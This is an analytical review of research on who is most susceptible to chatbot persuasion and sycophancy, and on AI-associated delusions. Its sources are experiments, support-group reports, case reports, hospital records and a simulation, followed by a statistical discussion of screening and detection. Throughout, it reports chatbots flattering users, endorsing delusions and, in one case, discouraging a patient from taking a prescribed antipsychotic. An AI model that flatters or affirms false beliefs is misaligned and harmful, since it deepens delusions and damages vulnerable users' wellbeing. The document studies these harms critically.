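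Agreeable people may also give generous ratings out of politeness, and people who trust AI may expect it to have influenced them. A control group that discussed something unrelated would have helped to test this. If people who trust AI also reported that a chat about gardening had changed their views on climate change, trust would be predicting how they answer the questionnaire rather than whether their beliefs changed.

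The result for need for cognition conflicts with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where chatbots had more trouble persuading people who enjoy thinking hard. Those participants solved puzzles with right answers, and the experiments measured whether they actually switched. Under the two-route account of persuasion, such people should be persuaded more than others by strong arguments and less by weak ones, so both findings could be correct. People who like to examine their own thinking might also simply notice, or report, more changes in it.

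#### Differences between people or between sliders

Carrillo and colleagues emphasise how much individuals differed. They tested how well their model explained each rating from the measured traits and features of the conversation, and how much the fit improved when the model allowed each person their own typical level.

| What people rated | Explained by traits and conversation | Added by each person's typical level |
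|---|---|---|
| Strength of their original arguments | 11% | 33% |
| How much their views had changed | 17% | 38% |
| How human the chatbot seemed | 21% | 43% |
| How much of an imaginary €100 they would keep from charity | 6% | 38% |

The 38% for opinion change could mean that some people are consistently easier to influence, or that people use the slider differently, with one person habitually answering around 70 and another around 20. The person's typical level adds about as much for every question, including the one about money, which suggests that slider habits explain part of it. Answers also clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Some of the stability is surely real, since people do differ in generosity and in how human a chatbot seems to them, but these figures can't separate real differences from slider habits.

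The machine-learning model did better, explaining 34% of the variation in reported opinion change, but that figure may be too high. The researchers trained the model on most of the conversations and tested it on the rest. Unless they put all four of a person's conversations in the same set, the model could have learned to recognise individuals from their age, household size and questionnaire scores, and then predicted that they would answer much as they had in other weeks.

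#### Who took part, and the word "only"

The researchers invited 2,545 people, of whom 814 completed all four conversations, and analysed 770 of these after quality checks. Some of the others presumably never started, but people who dislike chatbots had little reason to come back every week, so the sample probably leaves out many of those with the lowest trust. This could make trust look more or less important than it is in the general population.

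These problems don't rule out a link between trust and persuasion, and the conspiracy experiments support one with better measurements. The title's claim fails because "only" requires the effect of a conversation, b2 + b3(trait), to be about zero for people who score low. A sloping line shows just that high scorers report more change than low scorers, who may still change. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, people with minimal trust in AI still lowered their belief by about 10 points. Even the least movable quarter in the later project had a swing of 17.5 points.

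### Being told you are in the right

A chatbot that flatters people is quite different from one that argues against their beliefs or pushes them on questions they are unsure about. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested flattering chatbots in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). In two of their three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

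People who got the sycophantic reply rated themselves as more in the right, by 2.1 and 1.6 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants gave these ratings only once, after the conversation, so the experiments compare groups and don't measure how much anyone changed. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so the one-point difference in the live chat could mean that flattery raised people's confidence, that criticism lowered it, or both.

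*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists the traits the researchers tested as moderators in the first imagined-dispute experiment and the live chat: attitudes towards AI, the Big Five, age, gender, race, how often people used AI, and how many AI models they had heard of or used. The adjusted p-values imply about 22 tests for each outcome. With that many tests, about one will usually look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

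In these two experiments, only the effect of attitudes towards AI remained significant after statistical correction. In the imagined disputes, sycophancy increased people's sense of being in the right by an extra 0.31 points for each one-unit increase in how positive their attitudes were. This effect did not appear in the live chat. Before correction, non-binary participants appeared to differ by 2.6 points in their willingness to make amends, but that result was based on just ten people, which shows why the correction is needed.

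The correction may also have hidden a real pattern. Sycophancy reduced willingness to make amends more among people with more positive attitudes towards AI, by an extra 0.21 points per unit of attitude in the imagined disputes and 0.20 in the live chat. Neither result was significant after correction, but combining them gives an estimate of about −0.20 with a standard error of 0.055, which would easily have been. Choosing two matching results after the fact somewhat overstates their strength, but the evidence for attitudes towards AI is still better than a single significant result that failed to replicate would suggest. In the imagined disputes, sycophancy had less effect on willingness to make amends among people who used AI more, who were also persuaded less in the conspiracy studies, but this result wasn't significant after correction either.

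A more serious problem is that participants answered the questions about AI at the end. Someone who found the reply convincing might have come away liking AI more, whether it had flattered or criticised them. This would create the interaction that Cheng and colleagues found, even if participants' earlier attitudes made no difference. The conspiracy studies don't have this problem with trust, because participants reported it before the conversation.

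In the second imagined-dispute experiment, sycophancy also had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Each step up in perceived objectivity added 0.72 points to sycophancy's effect on their sense of being right. Perceived objectivity is a judgement about one particular adviser, not a stable trait, and people may well find an adviser more objective because it agrees with them.

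In the two experiments covered by the earlier version, none of the Big Five traits predicted a larger or smaller effect on feeling in the right or making amends. None of the 20 tests was significant, even before the correction. This is decent evidence against large differences, although the questionnaire measured personality crudely, with only two questions per trait.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI. Their results support the claim that the effect extends beyond a small vulnerable group, but they don't show that everyone is equally susceptible. With 800 people and this many tests, the live chat study would reliably detect a moderator only if it changed the effect by about 0.45 points per standard deviation, nearly half the average effect. It would probably have missed a trait that made some people a quarter more susceptible.

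### Why trusting users move in both directions

Costello and colleagues found that people who trust AI moved more whether the chatbot was promoting a conspiracy theory or debunking it. Trust therefore predicts how far a person moves but says nothing about whether they end up closer to the truth. That depends on the chatbot. If it argues for the truth in a share p of conversations and moves a person by m points each time:

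average movement towards the truth = m × (2p − 1)

Suppose a trusting user moves 20 points toward whatever a chatbot argues, and a distrustful user moves 10. If the chatbot argues for the truth nine times out of ten, the trusting user moves an average of 16 points toward the truth and the distrustful user 8. If it is right only half the time, neither gains on average. Even with the better chatbot, one conversation in ten moves the trusting user 20 points away from the truth, so trust brings a larger average benefit but also larger individual mistakes.

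Trusting users aren't necessarily gullible. They may trust a particular chatbot more than its track record justifies, but a general question about trusting "AI technologies like ChatGPT" doesn't measure that.

The chatbots argued both sides, so a habit of agreeing with every statement can't alone explain why trusting users looked susceptible. But people who tend to drag sliders a long way would look susceptible whichever side they heard. If they also give high ratings for trust, some of the link between trust and susceptibility could come from how they answer questions.

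It is also unclear whether trust itself makes people more likely to change their minds. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI, people trusted the supposed human more, yet sycophancy affected both groups about equally. Naveed and Fain (2026) found something similar in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, where 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People had less trust in a version that prioritised accuracy than in the standard one, but changed their opinions no less often. With around 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, if lowering trust doesn't make people harder to persuade, then trust as a trait may be a marker for something else, such as a general willingness to take advice.

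If trust does cause people to change their beliefs more, one persuasive conversation could make the next more persuasive. In the first conspiracy study, trust in AI rose by about a third of a standard deviation among people whom the chatbot had just misled, slightly more than among those it had argued with. At 5.4 points per standard deviation of trust, that would add nearly two points to the change in belief in the next conversation. However, the participants hadn't yet learned about the false claims, and nobody tested whether a second conversation persuaded them more.

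Moving the same person's views in both directions would be a stronger test than comparing different people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 53 people in Hong Kong. A chatbot pushed participants to be more lenient about acts they had judged harshly and stricter about acts they had judged mildly. Ratings moved in both directions and were still changed two weeks later. If susceptibility is a stable trait, the people who became much more lenient about one act should also have become much stricter about another. But only 26 people provided follow-up data in both directions, far too few to estimate that correlation with any confidence.

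### Traits that these experiments left out

This evidence doesn't cover most of the traits that older psychology would suggest as predictors of belief change. None of these experiments measured the traits in the left-hand column below.

| Trait nobody measured | Closest thing that someone did measure |
|---|---|
| Hypnotic suggestibility and phenomenological control | Nothing |
| Interrogative suggestibility | The general persuasion questionnaire that Jones and colleagues used |
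| Absorption and fantasy proneness | Openness, with two questions |
| Schizotypy, delusion-proneness and psychosis risk | General belief in conspiracy theories |
| Loneliness and attachment anxiety | Extraversion, which is about sociability |
| Reflective thinking, actively open-minded thinking, need for closure and jumping to conclusions | Need for cognition |

The substitute measures are poor, since an extravert can be lonely and a person can enjoy hard thinking without being good at catching their own mistakes. General belief in conspiracy theories is probably the most useful substitute, because it correlates with schizotypy at nearly 0.4. It did not clearly change how well the chatbot worked in the 2024 experiments. Even among people in the top tenth for conspiracy belief, confidence in their chosen theory fell nine points more than among controls. This is weak evidence that people high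 in schizotypy also respond to counterevidence, but it is not evidence of how they respond to encouragement.

Existing methods could fill these gaps. If the 3,996 participants in the conspiracy studies had answered the brief schizotypy questionnaire beforehand, the pooled data could probably have detected a difference of just over one point in either direction per standard deviation of schizotypy. A short loneliness scale would have been equally easy to add. Sycophancy experiments need these questionnaires even more, because theories about vulnerable users mostly concern chatbots that agree with them. They would also need a neutral chatbot and a rating before the conversation, so researchers could tell whether lonely or delusion-prone people had responded to the flattery or had been surer of themselves from the start.

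## What reported cases of AI-associated delusions show about the people in them

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, so evidence about who develops AI-associated delusions comes from existing cases, documented in reports to a support group, donated chat logs, psychiatrists' case reports and hospital records. Some of the people affected had long psychiatric histories and others had none. But most of this evidence covers only people who came to harm, so it can't show whether any trait made harm more likely.

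### Reports to a support group

The Human Line Project, a support group, used a form on its website to collect the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues studied. Ninety-five people described their own experience, and 90 described somebody else's, usually a relative's or a partner's.

Raters noted an earlier mental illness in 32.4% of the reports and an earlier psychotic disorder in 5.9%, but the two kinds of report differed greatly on this history. Taken at face value, the overall figures would suggest that about two-thirds of these people had been mentally well and that very few had been psychotic before.

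| Noted in the report | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) | All (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | 32.4% |
| Earlier psychotic disorder | 8.4% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |
| Belief that AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | 30.8% |

According to a note under Morrin and colleagues' table, the second-hand form had no question about earlier diagnoses. The eight people who mentioned one did so unprompted. The form did have questions about whether the person had become isolated and whether they had said the AI was conscious, and both are far more common in second-hand reports. Some of that difference may be real, since people with delusions often don't recognise them and families may report only the most severe cases. But the form's questions probably account for much of it.

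The 32.4% is therefore best read as a minimum. If the people described second-hand were as likely to have an earlier diagnosis as those who wrote about themselves, the overall share would be about 55%. If all 82 people whose second-hand reports mentioned no diagnosis had one, the share would be 77%.

Even the first-hand figure of 54.7% could be too low or too high. Someone with a long history of illness might blame a new episode on that illness and never contact a group about chatbots, or might be quicker to recognise the episode and report it. Nobody verified the diagnoses. The percentages also cover all 185 reports, including the 83 in which raters did not find clear delusions, so they don't describe only people with AI-associated delusions.

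Raters also judged that 44.9% of people were probably having their first episode of a new mental illness. They often disagreed about this (kappa of 0.35), and they made the judgement nearly twice as often for second-hand reports, where nobody had asked about earlier illness.

### Chat logs and clinical cases

Chat logs are more reliable than memory as evidence of what people and chatbots wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users, many of them from the same support group. One user discussed the drug DMT and new discoveries in physics with a chatbot, then tried to create a church. Another repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot until it claimed that the user's instructions had produced "emergent behavior". More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy.

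The logs contain almost no information about traits. The researchers asked some participants a few optional questions, such as their age and gender, and received no demographic details about those whose logs came through the support group. They also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which removed a possible comparison group. The sycophancy figure also lacks a comparison with ordinary users. If chatbots flatter them just as often, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became delusional.

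Psychiatrists' case reports include much more about the person. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, for which she took a stimulant. Short of sleep after being on call, she began using GPT-4o and tried to find out whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could never replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. After another sleepless night, she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him.

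Her delusions went away with treatment but returned three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling. She was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. This is some evidence that she could become delusional without a sycophantic chatbot, though the belief about her brother may have returned more easily because she had held it before. She also described a lifelong tendency towards magical thinking, which is part of positive schizotypy, but no one had measured it before she became ill.

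Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in total over six nights. During that time he talked at length with GPT-4o, which affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors prescribed. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause. The man later said that years of reliable use had led him to trust AI. This fits the link between trust and belief change in experiments, but people's explanations of their own psychosis are weak evidence.

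These two people were vulnerable mainly because of their circumstances. Both were short of sleep, had taken drugs that can contribute to psychosis, and had lost a close relative within the last few years. A personality questionnaire from the previous year would have missed most of this. Two cases aren't enough to establish whether temporary states matter more than stable traits in general, but researchers who measure only traits could overlook much of what makes people vulnerable.

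### The missing comparison group

Suppose that 30% of people with AI-associated delusions have a particular trait. To know whether the trait predicts delusions, we need to know how common it is among everyone who uses chatbots as heavily:

risk with the trait / average risk = share of cases with the trait / share of heavy users with the trait

If 10% of heavy users have the trait, those who have it are at three times the average risk (0.30 / 0.10). If 30% have it, their risk equals the average. The table below compares people with and without the trait in a hypothetical group of 100,000 heavy users, 100 of whom become delusional.

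| Heavy users with the trait | Delusions per 10,000 with the trait | Delusions per 10,000 without it | What the trait predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 8 | Nearly four times the risk |
| 30% | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| 50% | 6 | 14 | Less than half the risk |

The 100 cases are the same in every row, so researchers can't tell which row is true without also studying other users.

The general population is a poor comparison group for these cases, because heavy chatbot users are more likely to be at risk of psychosis. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 28% of AI users were at elevated risk, compared with about 47% of those who used a chatbot several times a day. Psychotic disorders appear in 5.9% of reports, and in 8.4% of first-hand reports, but affect only a few people in a hundred overall. This difference may only reflect who uses chatbots heavily, rather than a higher risk of delusions among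 people with these disorders.

A case-control study would compare people who developed delusions during heavy chatbot use with users who didn't. Clinics would be better than a support group for recruiting cases, because people who join the group already blame the chatbot. Comparing the cases with all chatbot users would show whether a trait predicts delusions for any reason, including by leading people to use chatbots more. A second comparison, with people who used the same chatbot for as many hours, would come closer to measuring susceptibility. Researchers would need to count only the hours before the delusion began, since someone who believes a chatbot is conscious has a new reason to talk to it.

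A study comparing cases with controls needn't be very large. It would need about 60 people in each group to detect a difference if 30% of cases and 10% of controls had a trait, and about 290 in each group if 20% of controls had it. Measuring traits after the fact is a harder problem, because a recent psychosis may itself raise a person's schizotypy score.

A cohort study avoids this by measuring traits first and then following people to see who becomes delusional. But if one in 1,000 heavy users developed delusions each year, researchers would have to follow 60,000 heavy users for a year to find 60 cases. A practical compromise would be to find cases within a large health study that had already given its participants personality questionnaires, then compare those cases with other heavy users in the same study.

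### Hospital records

The closest study so far to such a comparison is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). It searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. Among patients with a psychotic disorder, it found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. It compared these patients with 17 who had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

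| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis | Harmless use | Delusions about AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episode | 60.7% | 17.6% | 28.5% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57.1% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| History of psychiatric medication | 89.3% | 94.1% | 85.7% |

Only the difference in first episodes is statistically significant. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from the clinical notes. Patients who have been ill for years have more notes, so there are more chances that a clinician recorded a harmless use of ChatGPT, such as finding a recipe. This would raise the share of long-term patients in the harmless-use group.

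People having a first episode of psychosis may already have had another mental illness. Of the 28 patients, 11 had been psychotic before and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients had such a history. Unless the records count drugs prescribed for the episode itself, most of those 17 had already needed psychiatric treatment. Bergson and colleagues judged that a chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in just three.

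Everyone in this study had a psychotic disorder, so it can only show how patients whose chatbot use made them worse differ from other patients with psychosis, not which chatbot users become psychotic. Because the groups were so small, it could have detected only large differences in the patients' histories.

How much earlier psychiatric illness researchers find depends largely on where they look. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues, who found 38 patients whose notes described harm from chatbots. All 38 had a psychiatric disorder, because the notes came from a psychiatric service. Abesadze and colleagues conclude that earlier psychiatric illness is a common contributing factor across 35 reported instances, but several of the 35 are reviews or theoretical articles, and one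 is the Danish study itself.

### Vulnerable people or misleading chatbots

In these cases, chatbots may have triggered or worsened delusions in people who were already vulnerable. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) makes this argument using the stress-vulnerability model, which Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977. In that model, psychosis begins when stress exceeds what a predisposed person can cope with. A chatbot could add to the stress by keeping people awake and emotionally aroused, and by agreeing with suspicions that a therapist would question. Hudon and Stip list loneliness, past trauma, schizotypal traits and solitary use at night as possible risk factors.

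The clinical evidence mostly fits this explanation, but it is also compatible with chatbots making little difference. Delusions involved technology long before chatbots existed. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that a machine was controlling them through invisible wires. Olisaeloka and colleagues point out that a vulnerable person may start using chatbots heavily because of symptoms they already have.

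The rival explanation is that sycophancy, memory of past conversations and long use can mislead almost anyone. The two explanations are compatible, and Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people with mental health difficulties, with subtler effects on everyone else.

#### A model in which identical people diverge

The simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* supports the second explanation in principle. The simulated user starts 50% confident in a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, the user speaks for or against the claim, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. A sycophantic chatbot then offers whatever evidence best supports what the user just said, inventing it if necessary. The user takes this as an impartial report and updates by Bayes' theorem.

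As in the earlier schizotypy example, each reply multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 1.5, but here a reply can support either the false claim or the true one. If the user happens to voice the false claim first, their confidence in it rises to 60%. They are more likely to voice it again, and another supportive reply takes them to 69%. They reach 99% once supportive replies outnumber opposing ones by 12. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became convinced of the false claim and half of the true one, although all of them started out identical. Real people with the same traits could also diverge by chance, so the fact that only some users become delusional doesn't prove that they differed beforehand.

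But starting beliefs matter a great deal in this model. For a chatbot that is always sycophantic, the same rules give these results:

| Starting confidence in the false claim | Chance of becoming convinced of it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 26% |
| 31% | 10% |
| 23% | 3% |

A sceptical user usually states the true view, and the chatbot agrees with that too. So the model shows that an ideal reasoner can be misled about a question they are unsure of. It is much weaker evidence that a sycophantic chatbot would convince almost anyone of something they consider absurd.

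Real people, however, don't bring up ideas in proportion to how much they believe them. Someone who gives an idea only a 5% chance of being true may find it fascinating and bring it up every night. If the chatbot supports it each time, 19 replies are enough to raise their confidence to 99%. Preoccupation with an idea could therefore matter more than initial confidence in it, and traits such as absorption or loneliness might affect belief by making people return to the same subject.

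Knowing about sycophancy gives only partial protection against delusion. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them, and estimated how often it did so, were misled much less often but still sometimes became convinced of false beliefs. Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, and Eugene Torres, an accountant who thought he was trapped in a false universe, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but their delusions kept getting worse.

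#### Influence in real conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* estimates how much users and chatbots influenced each other in logs from 19 people. After a chatbot endorsed a delusion, the odds that the user would endorse one initially rose by a factor of about 3.5, but half of this influence was gone within one more message from the user. Users influenced chatbots much more strongly, but that influence faded faster. The largest influence overall was that of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, probably more because of how chatbots work than because of the user's personality.

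Users seemed to differ in how much the chatbot influenced them. A delusional message from the chatbot multiplied the odds by about 1.9 for someone one standard deviation below the average and by about 6.5 for someone one standard deviation above it. The paper describes this variation as smaller than the variation in how strongly users influenced chatbots, which is true in absolute terms. Relative to the average influence in each direction, it was slightly larger (50% compared with 42%), because chatbots influenced users much less on average.

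This comes closest to measuring susceptibility in people with AI-associated delusions, but it covers only 19 of them. They also used different chatbots and discussed different subjects, which could explain some of the variation. No one controlled what the chatbots wrote, so something other than the replies, such as a sleepless night, might have made a user's messages more delusional.

#### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

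In most of the 86 reports to Morrin and colleagues that gave a date, harm began between April and September 2025. People's traits didn't change that spring, but ChatGPT gained memory across conversations in April, and OpenAI acknowledged the same month that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Bergson and colleagues' cases also cluster in time, with 24 of the 28 documented after GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

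This is suggestive, but there are other explanations. The number of chatbot users was growing quickly. The support group's form opened in August 2025, when problems from the previous few months were fresh and newspapers were covering the subject. It closed the following February, before some people whose problems began late in 2025 would have recognised them. OpenAI also withdrew the sycophantic update within days, so it alone can't explain six months of cases, although GPT-4o remained fairly sycophantic without it.

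#### What each explanation predicts about traits

Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 heavy users are vulnerable, and that with an ordinary chatbot, ten of them become delusional, as do nine of the other 90,000. The chatbot then becomes more sycophantic. If the added sycophancy puts only vulnerable people at risk, their share of cases should rise. If it can mislead anyone, their share should fall.

| Effect of the change | Vulnerable cases | Other cases | Share of cases who are vulnerable |
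|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Multiplies the risk by five, for vulnerable people only | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| Multiplies everyone's risk by five | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Misleads an extra 10 in every 10,000 people, vulnerable or not | 20 | 99 | 17% |

In the third row, vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour are equally important, and the share doesn't change. In the last row, vulnerable people still have nearly twice the risk of others, even though they make up a small minority of cases. Finding many cases without a psychiatric history would therefore not show that such a history is irrelevant.

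Researchers could test these predictions by checking whether people whose delusions began in mid-2025 were less likely to have an earlier diagnosis than people whose delusions began at other times. Morrin and colleagues don't have enough data for this, because only 33 of the first-hand reports give a date and the second-hand form did not ask about diagnoses. Hospital records usually contain both dates and diagnoses, so repeating a study like Bergson and colleagues' across many hospitals could make the comparison possible.

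## Whether people at risk could be identified

A trait can multiply someone's risk several times and still be nearly useless for predicting who will be harmed. Serious harm from chatbots seems to be rare, so even a good test would mostly flag people who would not be harmed. A person's current behavior looks like a more promising warning sign than personality, although no published study seems to have measured how well either predicts AI-associated delusions.

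### Why most alarms would be false

A test's sensitivity is the share of people heading for harm whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. A company deciding what to do about a flagged user needs a different number, the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = flagged people who will come to harm / everyone flagged

Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them will come to harm. A test with 80% sensitivity flags 800 of the 1,000. If its specificity is also 80%, it wrongly flags a fifth of the other 999,000, which is 199,800 people. Of the 200,600 people flagged, 800 (0.4%) will come to harm, so there are about 250 false alarms for each correct flag.

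A single personality trait is unlikely to do even that well. Researchers often report how far apart two groups are as a standardised difference, d, which is the gap between their average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case is:

P(case scores higher) = Φ(d / √2)

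Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Random guessing would get 50%. The table shows the results if the company sets a cut-off that flags 20% of the people who won't come to harm.

| Standardised difference | Random case scores higher | Cases flagged | True cases among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 61% | 33% | 0.16% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 48% | 0.24% |
| 1.68 | 88% | 80% | 0.40% |

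Psychologists call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large, but a trait would need about twice that to match the test in the example. Trust in AI, the best predictor of belief change in the chatbot experiments, is much weaker. With a correlation of roughly 0.13, if we picked one person at random from the half whose beliefs changed more and one from the half whose beliefs changed less, the first would have the higher trust score only about 56% of the time.

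### Questionnaires at sign-up

A company could ask new users to fill in a questionnaire such as the PQ-B, which screens for early symptoms of psychosis. But 28% of the young adults in Buck and Maheux's survey met its cut-off for elevated risk, so using it to decide whom to warn wouldn't narrow the group much.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the PQ-B's accuracy. About 65 of the AI users said they had discovered hidden or secret truths through AI, and about 43 of those were in the elevated-risk group. The PQ-B therefore had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 75% for that experience. If it predicted real harm equally well, and one user in 1,000 came to harm, 0.26% of the people it flagged would be harmed. This is probably an overestimate, because the two questionnaires overlap.

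Asking chatbot users about earlier psychosis would have missed the 17 first-episode patients among Bergson and colleagues' 28 cases. Asking about psychiatric medication might have identified 25 of the 28, but it would also flag many users who have taken an antidepressant and will never become psychotic.

People may not answer honestly either. Someone who suspects technology companies of spying on them has a reason to hide that suspicion from one. A form filled in at sign-up also can't record a sleepless week or a bereavement that happens a year later.

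### Personality inferred from messages

Chatbot companies hold millions of words that their users have written, so they could try to infer traits without asking. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could estimate people's Big Five traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own questionnaire scores. In a second study that year, with Moran Cerf, they had a GPT-4 chatbot talk with people. The correlation averaged 0.44 when the chatbot tried to draw out information about personality, and 0.22 when the conversation was more natural.

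Newer models may well do better. But inference adds error to a prediction that was already weak. If a trait has a standardised difference of 0.8, and the inferred score is related to harm only through the trait, the difference shrinks in proportion to the correlation:

d(inferred) = correlation × d(trait)

If inferred trait scores correlate at 0.44 with actual scores, cases and non-cases differ by 0.35 standard deviations on the inferred scores, and a random case would outscore a random non-case 60% of the time. At a correlation of 0.22, the difference is 0.18 and the figure is 55%. Perfect inference would raise the figure only to 71%. The Big Five are also the wrong traits to infer, since they barely predict belief change, and accuracy for extraversion is weak evidence of accuracy for schizotypy or absorption.

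Role-play makes it even harder to infer a user's traits from a chat. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of donated conversations with AI companions, excluded 41 of 155 transcripts because they consisted only of storytelling, where a user's words needn't reflect their state of mind. Absorption seems most likely to matter in months of mystical role-play, but a model reading such a chat would have trouble telling the user from the character.

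### Warning signs in behaviour

Companies could instead look for signs that something is already going wrong. Some need no interpretation, such as an eight-hour session or conversations that run until dawn every night. Others depend on what people write. For example, feeling invincible after going without sleep could indicate mania. OpenAI said it would improve ChatGPT's ability to recognise users in this state, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025).

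Nguyen and colleagues published some of the few accuracy figures for detectors of this kind, though these cover emotional overreliance, not delusions. They defined 14 behaviours, such as deferring to the AI on emotional judgements or claiming that only the AI can meet one's needs. At least one appeared in 72 of 114 transcripts from Replika and Character.AI, but only 12 transcripts contained observable harm linked to the AI, such as distress or dependency. So if a system flagged every conversation with any of the 14 behaviours, at most one in six flagged conversations would contain observable harm, even among people who use companion apps.

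Language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily by the researchers' standard. For claims of exclusivity, the best detector had an F1 score of 0.957 out of 1. (F1 combines sensitivity with precision, or positive predictive value.) But a fifth of the messages in the test set contained such claims, compared with about 16 of the 12,726 user messages in the real conversations. If precision and sensitivity were both about 0.96 in the test, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the other messages. At that rate, it would produce about 137 false alarms and 15 correct detections across all the real conversations, a precision of 10%. Precision in the real conversations might be higher, because half of the negative examples in the test were deliberately difficult. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the test scores as estimates of precision in ordinary use.

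They recommend responding to recurring and compounding patterns rather than isolated messages. This makes sense statistically, because several independent signs are much less likely than one to appear by chance. It would also suit detecting delusions, since a month of escalating claims about cosmic significance is much stronger evidence than a single remark.

Another option is to monitor the chatbot's messages. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's delusional conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. OpenAI has since described using AI judges to look for its models' failures across millions of conversations. A company that finds its chatbot endorsing a delusion can correct the chatbot without deciding whether the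 user is ill. Adler's analysis covers only one case, so it can't show how often the same tools would flag harmless chats.

### What companies do now

OpenAI and Anthropic describe detecting acute danger in conversations, mostly related to suicide and violence. Neither describes screening users by personality.

When ChatGPT became more sycophantic in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. That October, the company published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional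 attachment to ChatGPT.

Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites 800 million weekly users for that time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and some would not be ill at all, so this is not the number of people ChatGPT made psychotic. OpenAI says it has to tolerate false positives to catch a useful share of rare cases, but the post gives neither the precision nor the sensitivity of its detector. If the detector wrongly flagged just one user in 2,000, and OpenAI didn't correct for this, false positives would make up about 70% of the 560,000. The estimate could also be too low if the detector missed people who hint at a delusion without stating it.

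OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that now lets adults nominate a friend or relative to be warned if they appear to be at risk of self-harm. When automated systems detect a serious concern, trained staff review the conversation, and if they agree, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour. Human review is one way to deal with a low positive predictive value, but it needs enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) covers a report that alerts for the parents of teenagers have also failed.

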